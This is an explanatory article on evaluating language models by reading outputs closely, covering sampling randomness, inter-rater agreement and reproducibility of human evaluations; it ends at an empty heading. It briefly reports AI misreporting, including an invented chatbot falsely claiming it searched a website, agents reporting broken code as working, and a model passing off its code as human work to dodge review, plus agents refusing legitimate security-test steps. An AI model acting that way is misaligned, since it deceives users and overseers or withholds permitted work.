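# Evaluating language models by reading their outputs closely, and how reliable that judgement is

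## What it means to evaluate a model by reading its outputs

Close reading, as a way to evaluate language models, means examining individual outputs in detail without a fixed list of things to look for. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. People who build or choose between these models want to know how a model behaves. Most published results are scores on standard tests, but many of these people also read a few dozen responses.

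The informal version of this is the vibe check, in which someone tries a model by hand to get a feel for how it behaves. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 users of AI tools and found that 82% had done a vibe check and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from social media and nearly all were technical, so the figures describe practitioners and probably not the public.

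People disagree about whether a reader can learn something true about a model by reading its outputs closely, and the disagreement depends a good deal on exactly what the reader sees.

### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model produces text in small pieces known as tokens. For Claude, the model family of the company Anthropic, a token comes to about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given a prompt (the text a user types, plus any instructions from the developer), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the response ends. The pick is normally a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting with the name of temperature controls how much chance enters into it. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, and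 T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the next token can be only one of two, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to about 94% and 6%, and doubling it changes them to about 67% and 33%. Because each token depends on all the tokens before it, one unlikely token near the start, such as "No" instead of "Yes", can change the rest of the response.

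The same prompt often gives different text even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, and Anthropic warns its customers of this. The differences arise because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. The order can change with the number of requests that a server handles together in one batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, concludes that this varying load is the main reason for the differences (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to a forum summary of the post, the lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions.

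Hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the system configuration, such as the type or number of processors, could alter the length of a response by up to 9,000 tokens, even with random sampling switched off. A provider may also put a new version of a model behind an old name without telling anyone, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. According to the tutorial site Real Python, Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models later than Claude Opus 4.6, so users cannot lower it to make outputs less random.

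An output is one sample from the many that the same prompt could have produced. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) with a 75% chance of success on each attempt. The chance that it succeeds on three attempts in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, so someone who reads three attempts has that chance of seeing no failure.

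### What a transcript contains

A transcript is the full record of one conversation or one agent's attempt at a task. A simple chatbot's transcript may contain little more than the user's messages and the replies. An agent's transcript also includes each tool call, such as a web search or a command run on a computer, and the tool's result. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, describes the surrounding log as usually including timestamps and token counts, and sometimes the attempt's score.

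The dull parts of a transcript can matter most. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the model under test a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later.

Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, which is the state of the world when the attempt ends. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a reader who has only the transcript can miss the error.

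Readers outside the AI companies usually also can't see the full reasoning that many current models generate before they answer. OpenAI does not show this reasoning to developers who use its programming interface. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers who use Claude can get only a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. On recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2, the interface leaves out even the summary unless the developer asks for it.

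### One answer, judged four ways

The judgement of a reply can depend heavily on the evaluation method, as an invented example shows. A woman asks a chatbot with web search whether the city museum is open next Monday, and mentions that she is bringing her mother, who uses a wheelchair. The chatbot replies that it has checked the museum's website, that the museum is open until five, and that the outing sounds like a wonderful idea. The opening hours are correct, but the reply doesn't mention wheelchair access, and the chatbot never ran a search.

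A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. If the woman's question were part of one, the scoring rule would compare the reply with an answer key ("open until 17:00") and mark it correct. The evaluators would keep only a score of 1, which goes into an average, and lose the details about the wheelchair and the search that never happened. The considerable advantage is that they can put the same thousand questions to next month's model for little money and compare the two averages.

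In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their overall reactions. The woman, who has version B, presses the thumbs-up button and comes back the next day. The company records those two events and doesn't need to read the text. It learns how real users respond, which no answer key contains, but this takes days or weeks of traffic, and Anthropic notes that the result gives little indication of why a metric changed. Users may also reward the wrong thing, a risk that became public when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

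In scored human rating, a trained person fills in a form about the reply. The rater gives it 5 out of 5 for accuracy, 3 for helpfulness because of the wheelchair, and 5 for tone. Several raters can score the same reply, which makes the method suitable for matters of taste, though it is slow and expensive. The form has no box for claiming to have done something that never happened, and a rater who sees only the reply could hardly suspect that the claim is false.

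The close reader goes through the whole transcript, sees the model's claim that it checked the website, and finds no search. She describes the false claim in a sentence and attaches the passage. The benchmark, the A/B test and the rating form would not have produced that description. But she doesn't know how common the false claim is. It might appear in one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand. She may also have picked this transcript arbitrarily, and a colleague might have written only about the wheelchair and missed the false claim. Anthropic lists similar drawbacks of manual review. It takes time and does not scale, its coverage is uneven, and the result can vary with the reviewer or the reviewer's fatigue.

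### Noticing and measuring

In that example, the reader noticed a behaviour that nobody had named. Estimating how common a named behaviour is is a different task, and much confusion about close reading comes from mistaking the first for the second.

Noticing what a model does and estimating how often it does it call for different choices of what to read. Someone who wants to notice things should look for unusual transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest, for instance, reading those where an agent succeeded in suspiciously few steps, or where it solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also advise reading more of any rare but important category, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. A sample chosen this way is good for discovery, but as it stands it can't be used to estimate how often anything happens, because the reader has deliberately included so many unusual cases.

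Their guide follows one case from noticing a problem to estimating how often it occurs. The team was testing models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and the scores were lower than expected. Team members read a small number of the failed attempts and found several in which the agent had refused a key step, often calling it too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. To see roughly how common this was, they searched all the transcripts for words that suggest a refusal ("dangerous", "not able", "sorry"), but found only a few cases. When they read the results, they saw that the search had missed refusals because models phrased them in many different ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the words.

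So the team defined four categories: the agent never refuses, refuses at first but then makes real progress, avoids the task without saying so, or refuses persistently and never tries. These definitions let the team build a scanner, an automatic check that flags a feature in many transcripts, and test its labels against a person's. This scanner used a language model to read the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues say bluntly that the early exploration is not rigorous evidence without the systematic analysis. But the exploration did give them something to analyse, since nobody had set out to count refusals.

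The reader of the museum transcript would likewise have to define the behaviour in writing ("the reply claims an action that does not appear in the transcript"), draw a few hundred conversations at random and have people mark each one. A codebook is a set of written definitions like this one that specify what readers should mark and how.

### Agreement and truth

Reliability is the degree to which repeated judgements of the same outputs match, whether they come from different readers or from one reader on two occasions. Reproducibility is whether repeating the whole evaluation, by the same team or another, gives the same result. The repeat may use new outputs, so a study with perfectly reliable readers can still fail to reproduce because the model's responses changed. Validity is whether a judgement measures what it is claimed to measure.

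The obvious measure of agreement between two readers, the share of outputs on which they gave the same verdict, overstates their agreement on rare behaviours. Suppose two readers go through 100 transcripts and each flags 10 as containing a false claim, but only 5 transcripts are flagged by both. They gave the same verdict on 90% of the transcripts, even though each reader flagged only half of the transcripts the other did.

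| | Reader B flags | Reader B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reader A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 transcripts, or 90%. Yet most of that agreement would appear even if neither of them had read a word. Two people who each flag 10% of transcripts at random will both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them and both pass over 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes 82% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

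κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. If each reader had flagged 50 transcripts, 45 of them the same, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would rise to 0.80.

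Readers can agree closely enough to produce a high kappa and still be wrong. If ten people read the museum reply without the tool calls and are asked whether it is honest, all ten may well wrongly say yes, because the evidence is in the tool calls. Automated scoring can also be consistently wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, and Anthropic reports that one cause was a scoring rule that rejected "96.12" because the key had "96.124991…". That rule would reject the same answer every time. The score rose to 95% after a researcher found this and other faults and the team also gave the model a less restrictive set-up.

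Validity is hard to establish because people can seldom directly observe what they want to know about. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social science term "construct" for a quantity, such as mathematical reasoning, that nobody can measure directly. The evidence for validity is therefore indirect. Different measures of the same construct should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from measures of other things (discriminant validity). For example, readers' scores for honesty should track the number of false claims, not politeness. Tests have the same problem as readers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low.

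Sometimes the quality being judged depends on who is asking, so readers have no single answer to agree on about which model is better. Itzhak and colleagues had three language models judge two models' answers to coding problems from a beginner's viewpoint. The judges included the two models being compared. One of the two won 3% of the comparisons on the standard prompts, 6% after neutral rewording, and 77% after the experimenters rewrote the prompts to suit a beginner.

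### What is in dispute

Defenders of close reading say that it finds behaviour no test was written to catch, and that this alone justifies the time it takes. Critics say a reader's judgement counts as evidence only if the reader followed a recorded protocol that someone else could repeat. Others think models should do most of the reading, because models now produce more text than any group of people can read.

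These views differ on four factual questions. Do readers find real faults that tests miss, or mostly see what they expected to see? Do they agree with one another, and with their own earlier verdicts? Does expertise make someone a better reader? How much can a sample of outputs show about a model that will produce millions more?

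## The case for close reading: it can find behaviour nobody thought to test for

A benchmark scores only the behaviours its writers thought to test for. Defenders of close reading expect models to go wrong in more ways than anyone can list, so they want someone to read what the models write.

### The argument

Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Whoever builds a test chooses its target beforehand.
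2. Models sometimes do things that matter and that nobody has yet named.
3. So at any given time, some behaviour that matters lies outside every test.
4. People who read outputs without a fixed list notice some of that behaviour, often enough to repay the time.
5. So anyone who evaluates a model should read some of its outputs closely, whatever tests they also run.

Test builders choose what to test for beforehand, almost by definition. A test can still reveal a problem by accident, as the low Cybench scores did, but even then the team had to read the failed attempts to learn what was wrong.

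Models also do things nobody has named. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports how the company tested them, includes examples of Claude falling short of human researchers. In one, Claude tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. An evaluator could easily write a test for that now, but few people would have thought to do so beforehand.

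The case for close reading depends mainly on readers noticing behaviour nobody thought to test for, and doing so often enough. Readers might instead miss the behaviour that matters, or spend their time on patterns that are due to chance. If reading mostly turned up what tests had already found, the gaps in those tests would not be a reason to read outputs closely.

### What a score leaves out

Suppose two coding agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks. When they fail, the first ends with a message that the task is unfinished, while the second submits broken code with a message that everything works. Both score 80%, but an engineer who uses the first agent knows which 20 tasks still need attention, and one who uses the second has to check all 100. The benchmark's designers could add a score for false reports of success, but only once they knew that agents make them. An average score can also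 hide changes between versions, since an update that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others leaves it unchanged.

Tone is harder to score, because people tend to notice it before they can define it. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Results-Actionability Gap*, an interview study of people who build products on language models. One team tested its chatbot with a varied group of users, and a young Black woman said it seemed "really patronizing". It hadn't seemed that way to the team. A test for condescension would need observable signs, such as explaining a word the user has just used correctly or praising her for an ordinary question. Probably nobody would list those signs until somebody had felt talked down to.

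The story also weakens the case for close reading a little. The chatbot's makers had presumably read many of its replies and missed the problem, which a different reader then noticed. A team that reads its own model's outputs may overlook the same problems as whoever wrote its tests.

### How a vibe check proceeds

The best-documented form of the practice is the vibe check, which Itzhak and colleagues call vibe-testing. They define it as evaluation through interaction, in which people adapt both what they ask the model and how they judge its answers, to capture how useful the model is and what it is like to use, which benchmarks may miss. Vibe-testing overlaps with close reading, but a vibe-tester may know from the start what she cares about, such as brevity, and may only skim the replies.

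She begins by choosing prompts, usually from her own work, where she knows what a good answer looks like. Itzhak and colleagues list seven things that testers vary at this stage, which they call input dimensions:

- the type of task
- its complexity
- its real-world setting
- the role or audience that the model should write for
- how much the prompt leaves unsaid
- how tightly it restricts the answer
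- whether it comes with reference material, such as a document or some code

One example prompt, from the website Tom's Guide, asked for an explanation in terms of cooking for a non-technical audience. A tester could make that prompt stricter by demanding exactly three analogies, or vaguer by leaving out the audience. Vague prompts are useful because they show whether a model asks for the missing detail or guesses.

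She then sends the same prompt several times to see whether the behaviour is a habit, appearing in, say, nine replies out of ten, or a one-off slip.

Many testers also send the prompt to a second model and read the answers side by side. A reader may think a long-winded reply is normal until she sees another model answer in three lines. Itzhak and colleagues read some answers this way in their experiment, where models judging from a beginner's viewpoint almost always preferred the smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, to GPT-5.1 on standard coding prompts. The researchers couldn't tell why from the win rates, but when they looked at the answers, they saw that GPT-5.1 often gave a concise solution while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length, like a tutor.

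When something looks odd, the reader follows it up by changing one thing at a time. The reader who caught the false claim about the museum's website could ask about a library instead, leave out the mother and the wheelchair, or remove the search tool. If the false claim appears only when the tool is available, she has learned something she could not have learned from one transcript. She could also ask the model why it made the claim, but its answer would be another output and only weak evidence about the cause.

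A close reader should also keep notes. A designer of a creative writing assistant told van der Maden and colleagues about a "gigantic spreadsheet" in which she ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters. She judged whether each reply sounded like a real person and like that character, gave marks out of ten, and then compared the prompts. The spreadsheet made the comparison orderly, but the marks were her own judgement, and she still described the result as based on vibes.

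### What testers look for

To find out what people judge in the replies, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and technology news. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete prompt or task, and include a qualitative judgement. Two language models extracted the individual tests and proposed recurring themes, and the researchers checked the extracts and drew up their own lists in parallel. (They picked the two models for this job by vibe-testing.) They ended up with eleven output dimensions. Correctness, clarity and trustworthiness are familiar from ordinary tests, and one dimension, the way the tester sets up the comparison, is really part of the procedure. The other seven are these:

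| Output dimension | What the tester judges | A typical remark |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | How tiring the reply is to follow | "Too much at once" |
| Style and tone | Whether it suits the user and the occasion | "Sounds like marketing" |
| Workflow fit | Whether the user can put it straight to use | "I can paste this into my codebase" |
| Friction | Whether the model resists what the user wants | "It kept insisting" |
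| Ambiguity handling | Whether it asks or makes sensible assumptions | "Asked the right questions" |
| Reliability | Whether results hold across reruns and small changes | "Breaks with tiny changes" |
| Anthropomorphism | Whether the exchange feels human or robotic | "Too template-y" |

The 40 comparisons show that people who compare models in public consider many qualities that an answer key would not contain. They can't show how common any of these judgements is, because the researchers searched for sources with words such as "feels" and "vibes" and chose the final set for variety.

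The researchers' survey also asked what people use to judge outputs. Correctness was the most common answer, at 92%, followed by clarity at 59% and fit with their workflow at 41%. Much of what people call vibe-testing is therefore a small private benchmark, run on tasks the tester knows well. This is useful, but it isn't a way of finding behaviour that nobody had named. Although 86% had come across a model that felt different from its scores, the scores may still have been right. Someone who tries a model on five tasks and finds it worse than its reputation may have picked five unusual tasks.

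### Vibe checks at work

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people for 45 to 60 minutes each between February and May 2025. They recruited participants through professional networks, social media and industry conferences. The participants included researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketers. Their companies ranged from tiny start-ups to the Fortune 500, in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Nearly all built products on models that other companies had trained.

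Twelve of the 19 participants described starting their evaluation with vibe checks, and one called them "irreplaceable". Some used them as a quick first look when a new model came out. One participant showed colleagues a flawed prototype so that they would see the errors and think about safeguards. Others used the checks to decide what to measure. A data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement first tried some prompts by hand to learn what to look for in the responses. He then generated many more responses, with different models and settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate. A participant from an educational company kept a growing list of what he liked and disliked in the outputs, and turned it into written criteria.

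In these cases, somebody noticed a quality first and defined it later, which is the process defenders of close reading have in mind. But only three participants could explain at all clearly what they did during a vibe check, while others spoke of a "gut feeling". That makes it hard, even for colleagues, to tell a careful reader from a careless one.

Reading can also raise false alarms. One participant described sessions in which users thought aloud while trying a voice system for cars. Sometimes the system did something only roughly related to the request, and the technical staff thought it was a bug, but the user was delighted.

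Finding a fault also doesn't show a team how to fix it. Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, which is the gap in the study's title. The chatbot's makers couldn't tell from the word "patronizing" whether to change the tone of the instructions, the persona, the length of the replies or the whole flow of the conversation. Scores can have the same problem. Another participant complained that a score of 4.6 out of ten is little help to someone who doesn't know what caused it.

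Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that vibe checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should support them instead of trying to replace them. They cite as part of their evidence two earlier studies, one of them at Microsoft, that also found heavy reliance on manual testing. This is suggestive, but people may keep reading outputs by hand because it works or because they lack the time and staff for anything else, and it is hard to tell which from interviews. Several participants clearly wanted something more systematic.

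### Anthropic's published impressions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, was the company's first to include a section called "Impressions". Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of partners, largely because of its hacking abilities, so most people could not talk to it and share striking outputs, which is how the public normally gets to know a new model. Anthropic added that the subtle aspects of a model's character are often difficult to capture in formal evaluations.

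The section draws on observations from staff in various roles who had been testing the model for weeks. For one part of it, Anthropic gave the model access to internal discussions about it and asked it to describe its own behaviour. Separate runs gave consistent answers, but this is weak evidence that the answers were accurate, because the runs drew on the same kind of discussions and could repeat the same mistakes. Anthropic also warns that the model tends to produce overly neat stories.

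A test writer would probably not have thought to test for some of the behaviour that staff observed. When the model handed parts of a task to subagents (other AI agents working under its direction), staff sometimes found its manner "disrespectful". It wrote curt commands that could read as shouting, and it explained trivial points at length while leaving out context that the subagent needed. Anthropic suggests that curt instructions may just be efficient, but it wants to monitor the tendency in case it affects the model's behaviour more widely.

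Users also noticed that the model tended to end conversations sooner than they expected, even on pleasant topics. The card also reports a related experiment, in which Anthropic connected each of several models to a copy of itself for 30 turns, 200 times per model, with an instruction to act freely. Of Mythos Preview's conversations, 55% ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended in exchanges of single emoji, in 57% of its conversations. The result fits what users had noticed, though a conversation between two copies of a model is very different from one with a person asking for advice.

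A third example began as a joke, when a user ran one-off tests that sent earlier Claude models nothing but "hi", over and over. Claude Sonnet 3.5 threatened to stop responding and then answered "[No response]", while Claude Opus 4 listed a fun fact for each number. Anthropic first studied this at scale with Mythos Preview. Its replies followed a fairly regular pattern. It commented on the repetition in puzzlement for about seven turns, then developed a story or game over 50 to 100 turns, and finally sent only single emoji or a bare "hi". Many of the stories touched on loneliness. People can use the model without knowing this, but one user's joke led to the discovery of a pattern that others could look for.

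Anthropic strongly warns people to treat these observations as illustrative and not as evidence for or against the formal evaluations. Even its confident statements about the model reflect one context and one conversation partner, and "might not hold in another setting". In the card's section on software engineering, for example, testers who left the model alone with long tasks were enthusiastic, but some who worked with it interactively found it too slow. If Anthropic had asked only one of those groups, it would have published a different impression.

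The day after publication, Anthropic also removed a quotation from the section's anecdotes because it came from Claude Opus 4.6. Apparently nobody had noticed earlier that it did not sound like Mythos Preview.

The section has not become a regular feature. It does not appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September. The most likely reason is that anyone could now use Opus 4.8 and the Fable models and form their own impressions. But some of the same material appears under other headings. The May and June cards both include casual reports from staff who tried the model before release, and the May card discusses "notable qualitative patterns" such as over-elaborate refusals. In November, Anthropic told customers in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude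 Mythos 5.2* (2026) that testers found the new models to "communicate more clearly" than their predecessors.

### Is this only anecdote?

A critic can fairly object that all of this is anecdote, because a reader writes down the few replies that stuck in her mind and forgets the rest. The usual defence of close reading is that readers use it to form hypotheses, which they then test with other methods. A hypothesis needs much less support than a conclusion. One curt message to a subagent is enough reason to read a few hundred more, since the team loses only an afternoon if the hunch is wrong.

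A single transcript can be enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way. If the record is complete and genuine, the transcript in which Claude passed off its code as a person's work proves that the model did this at least once. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether other models are any better. Even the claim that it happened depends on good records, as Anthropic's misplaced quotation shows.

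However, if reading only proposes hypotheses, nobody can conclude from a vibe check that one model is warmer than another, or that an update has made a model worse, though people like to draw these conclusions. Teams often never test the hypotheses and end up treating them as findings. Eleven of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had tried to turn their informal methods into something reusable, and most had not got as far as they wanted. One described the current state as "not at all scientific".

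The examples are also biased towards successes. Spotting a patronising chatbot gives a reader more to report than finding nothing in a hundred transcripts, and neither the interviews nor Anthropic's card includes a count of the hunches that led to no finding. The examples are good evidence that readers sometimes notice behaviour nobody had named, but much weaker evidence that they do so often enough to justify the hours of reading.

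## The case for recorded protocols: a judgement that cannot be repeated is weak evidence

When a team reports that its chatbot sounds patronising but doesn't record how it reached that judgement, outsiders have to take the readers' word for it. Researchers who study human evaluation, in which people judge a system's outputs, think this is inadequate. Others can check the judgement only if they know which outputs the readers saw, what instructions they were given, and how the team turned their verdicts into a result. An unrecorded impression may still be right, but other people have little reason to believe it.

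### Why agreement among readers is not enough

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) make this case most directly in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*. They work in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language. They start from the premise that a human evaluation should support the same conclusions when repeated. Researchers hardly ever test this. More often they measure how much the readers within one study agree, which Belz and colleagues consider far from enough to show that a repeat would lead to the same conclusions.

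Readers in one study share the same instructions, screen and batch of outputs. If vague instructions make everyone more lenient, or a script miscounts the answers, the readers can agree closely and a second team will still get a different result.

*With a Little Help from the Authors* (Plátek, Lango and Dušek, 2023) repeated an evaluation of a program that highlights phrases a machine translation seems to have left out. In the original study, two readers checked the highlighted phrases and found a real translation error in 39% of cases. Two new readers, given the same phrases, instructions and screen, found one in 22%. Yet the new pair agreed with each other slightly more than the original pair had, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 against 0.53 across the whole task.

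A result can also be repeatable when the judges disagree with one another. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated an earlier study by asking three people to rank explanations of fact checks by how well they covered the important points. Agreement was poor, at 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect), compared with 0.26 in the original study. But both studies ranked the human-written explanations first and the two models' explanations in the same order behind them, presumably because averaging over 40 claims evened out much of the disagreement.

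Unreliable human verdicts also affect automatic measures of quality, including model readers, because developers check those measures against people's judgements. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that if nobody knows how reliable the human judgements are, the reliability of the automatic measures is also unknown.

### Trying to repeat old studies

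Criticism of evaluation methods has rarely concerned record-keeping. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers on the subject from 1981 to 2024, and only 24 of them dealt with what researchers report.

One problem is vocabulary. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) covers 165 papers in which people had judged computer-written text. The papers used so many different quality criteria, in such different ways, that their results were hard to compare. The same term can also mean different things. One evaluation of computer-written football reports scored "fluency" with two separate statements, one about grammar and the other about readability. Two studies could each use one of these statements and both report fluency, though one measured grammar and the other readability.

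Belz and her colleagues then tried to find studies they could repeat. They searched five years of papers from a leading conference and a leading journal and found 177 that mentioned human evaluation and participants. After they removed papers with no new evaluation of outputs, and a few that would have cost too much or needed specialists such as doctors, 116 remained. They judged that fewer than 5% of these contained enough public information to repeat the evaluation.

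So Belz and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers. Only 39% replied, even after reminders, and many of those could not help, most often because a graduate student had moved on and nobody had kept the files. Twenty authors supplied enough to continue. After several more rounds of questions, Belz and colleagues had the basic details of 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116. As a check, they drew 20 other papers at random, and again only one (5%) had made the essential materials public. It was clear in only 3 of the 26 experiments in those papers whether the readers had received proper instructions.

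Belz and colleagues chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. Across the studies they examined, published figures contained mistakes that made systems look better or worse than they were. In one study, the researchers meant to shuffle the order of the outputs but did it incorrectly. In another, the researchers settled disagreements by picking a preferred participant instead of taking an average. Belz and colleagues did not name the papers, because of the risk to reputations.

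A missing record doesn't prove that a result was wrong, and the authors who never replied may have kept perfect records. But the flaws were found only when somebody tried to repeat the experiments, so studies that nobody can repeat may well contain similar flaws.

### How a repeat works

The search was part of ReproHum, a project in which laboratories in several countries repeat published human evaluations. Its organisers had planned to repeat the originals exactly. After finding so many gaps and errors, they decided instead to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two laboratories run it independently. Most results have appeared through shared tasks, in which separate teams work on the same problem under common rules. There have been five rounds since 2021, the first two called ReproGen and the rest ReproNLP.

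*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which each laboratory repeats one judgement, such as readability, on one dataset. The laboratory gets ethical approval, works out fair pay by a common formula and fills in a datasheet describing the experiment. Its staff may not contact the original authors or the other laboratory, in case this influences the outcome. They then collect the judgements and report the old and new results side by side.

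In 2023 the organisers tried to resolve every uncertainty about the original experiment. They later abandoned this as infeasible, arguing that a sound experiment should give similar results despite minor differences. Now, when something is unclear, the laboratories propose a solution, and both use it once the organisers approve it.

There is no single criterion for whether a repeated evaluation has reproduced the original. The organisers compare individual scores, check whether the systems' scores are correlated between the two evaluations, and count how many pairs of systems rank in the same order both times. If readers labelled pieces of text, the organisers can also measure how often the labels match.

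### The coefficient of variation

For individual scores, ReproHum uses the coefficient of variation, which is the spread of a set of scores as a percentage of their average. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, took it from metrology, the science of measurement, and illustrated it with an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings over about 30 years, during which conservators cleaned the ring, ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams and had a coefficient of 2.61.

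The version for small samples is

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

Here n is the number of scores, m is their mean, and s* is their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The factor in brackets also corrects for small samples.

Suppose one team's readers give a system an average of 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, and another team's readers give it 3.4. The lowest point of the scale has to be 0, because otherwise the same ratings would look more alike on a scale from 1 to 5 than on one from 0 to 4. So the scores become 3.0 and 2.4, with a mean of 2.7. Their ordinary standard deviation is 0.424, and the correction for having only two scores raises it to 0.532. The result is

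CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/8) × 0.532 / 2.7 ≈ 22.2

Without the shift it would have been 16.2, which would have made the repeat look better than it was. With only two scores, the corrected formula is almost exactly the difference divided by the mean, which here is 0.6 / 2.7, or about 22%.

Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, values between about 10 and about 30 medium, and higher values poor, so this repeat would count as medium. They based these bands on the repeats they have collected so far, and the bands don't measure how much variation a user can tolerate.

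The coefficient is also higher for the same difference when scores are low. If the second team had marked a weaker system down by the same 0.6 points, from 2.0 to 1.4, the coefficient would be about 85. Two scores are also very few for estimating a spread, and Belz recommends at least three. In one of her examples with two scores, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation ran from −2.75 to 3.92, although a standard deviation can't be negative.

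### How well the repeats matched

The 2025 round, which the organisers expect to be the last, produced eight new repeats of six evaluations. Each coefficient in the table is an average over the systems in that evaluation.

| What readers judged | Readers in each repeat | CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Closeness in meaning of paraphrases | 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
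| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The readability study shows why one measure isn't enough. The new readers scored every system between half a point and a full point lower, but ranked the systems in the same order. Someone choosing the best system would have made the same choice, but someone who needed a score of at least 4 would have decided differently, because the best automatic system fell from 4.71 to 3.85.

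The new readers' results differed greatly from the original ones. In the study of rewritten sentences, the original readers rated one system the best of six, at 90 out of 100, but the new readers rated it the worst, at 46. In the study of definitions, the original readers found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' outputs. The new readers found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, which makes the systems practically indistinguishable.

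The organisers list results for 26 judgements across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds. By their bands, 8 count as good, 13 as medium and 5 as poor. This is better than the record before ReproHum, when Belz and colleagues found no repeated experiment that ranked all its systems in the same order as the original. But the 26 judgements come from studies whose authors replied to emails and had kept their files, so evaluations with no surviving records could easily do worse.

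Some attempts to repeat an evaluation failed even with the project's help. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an evaluation of how fluently a language model continues a text. They had limited information about the original and no access to its individual responses, so they had difficulty identifying the source of the difference.

Some designs seem to be more repeatable. Evaluations with more readers tended to have lower coefficients, and so did those with three or fewer possible answers. The coefficient averaged 16 when readers compared outputs and 23 when they rated each output by itself. The two worst results came from asking readers to count things, such as redundant passages. These patterns come from 26 results, not from experiments that changed one feature at a time, and some of the features occurred together. The paraphrase study, for example,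 had many readers, two possible answers and direct comparisons.

When a repeat evaluation contradicts the original, somebody still has to decide which to believe. In 2025 the organisers gave the same task to several language models as a "sanity check". The models ranked the systems as the original readers had for the scientific definitions, but the result for the rewritten sentences was inconclusive. Belz and colleagues stress that a group of readers who disagree with the models may have done careful work and simply be unusual. The models could also share a mistake with one group of readers, so their rankings are at most weak evidence of which group is right.

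### What recent papers leave out

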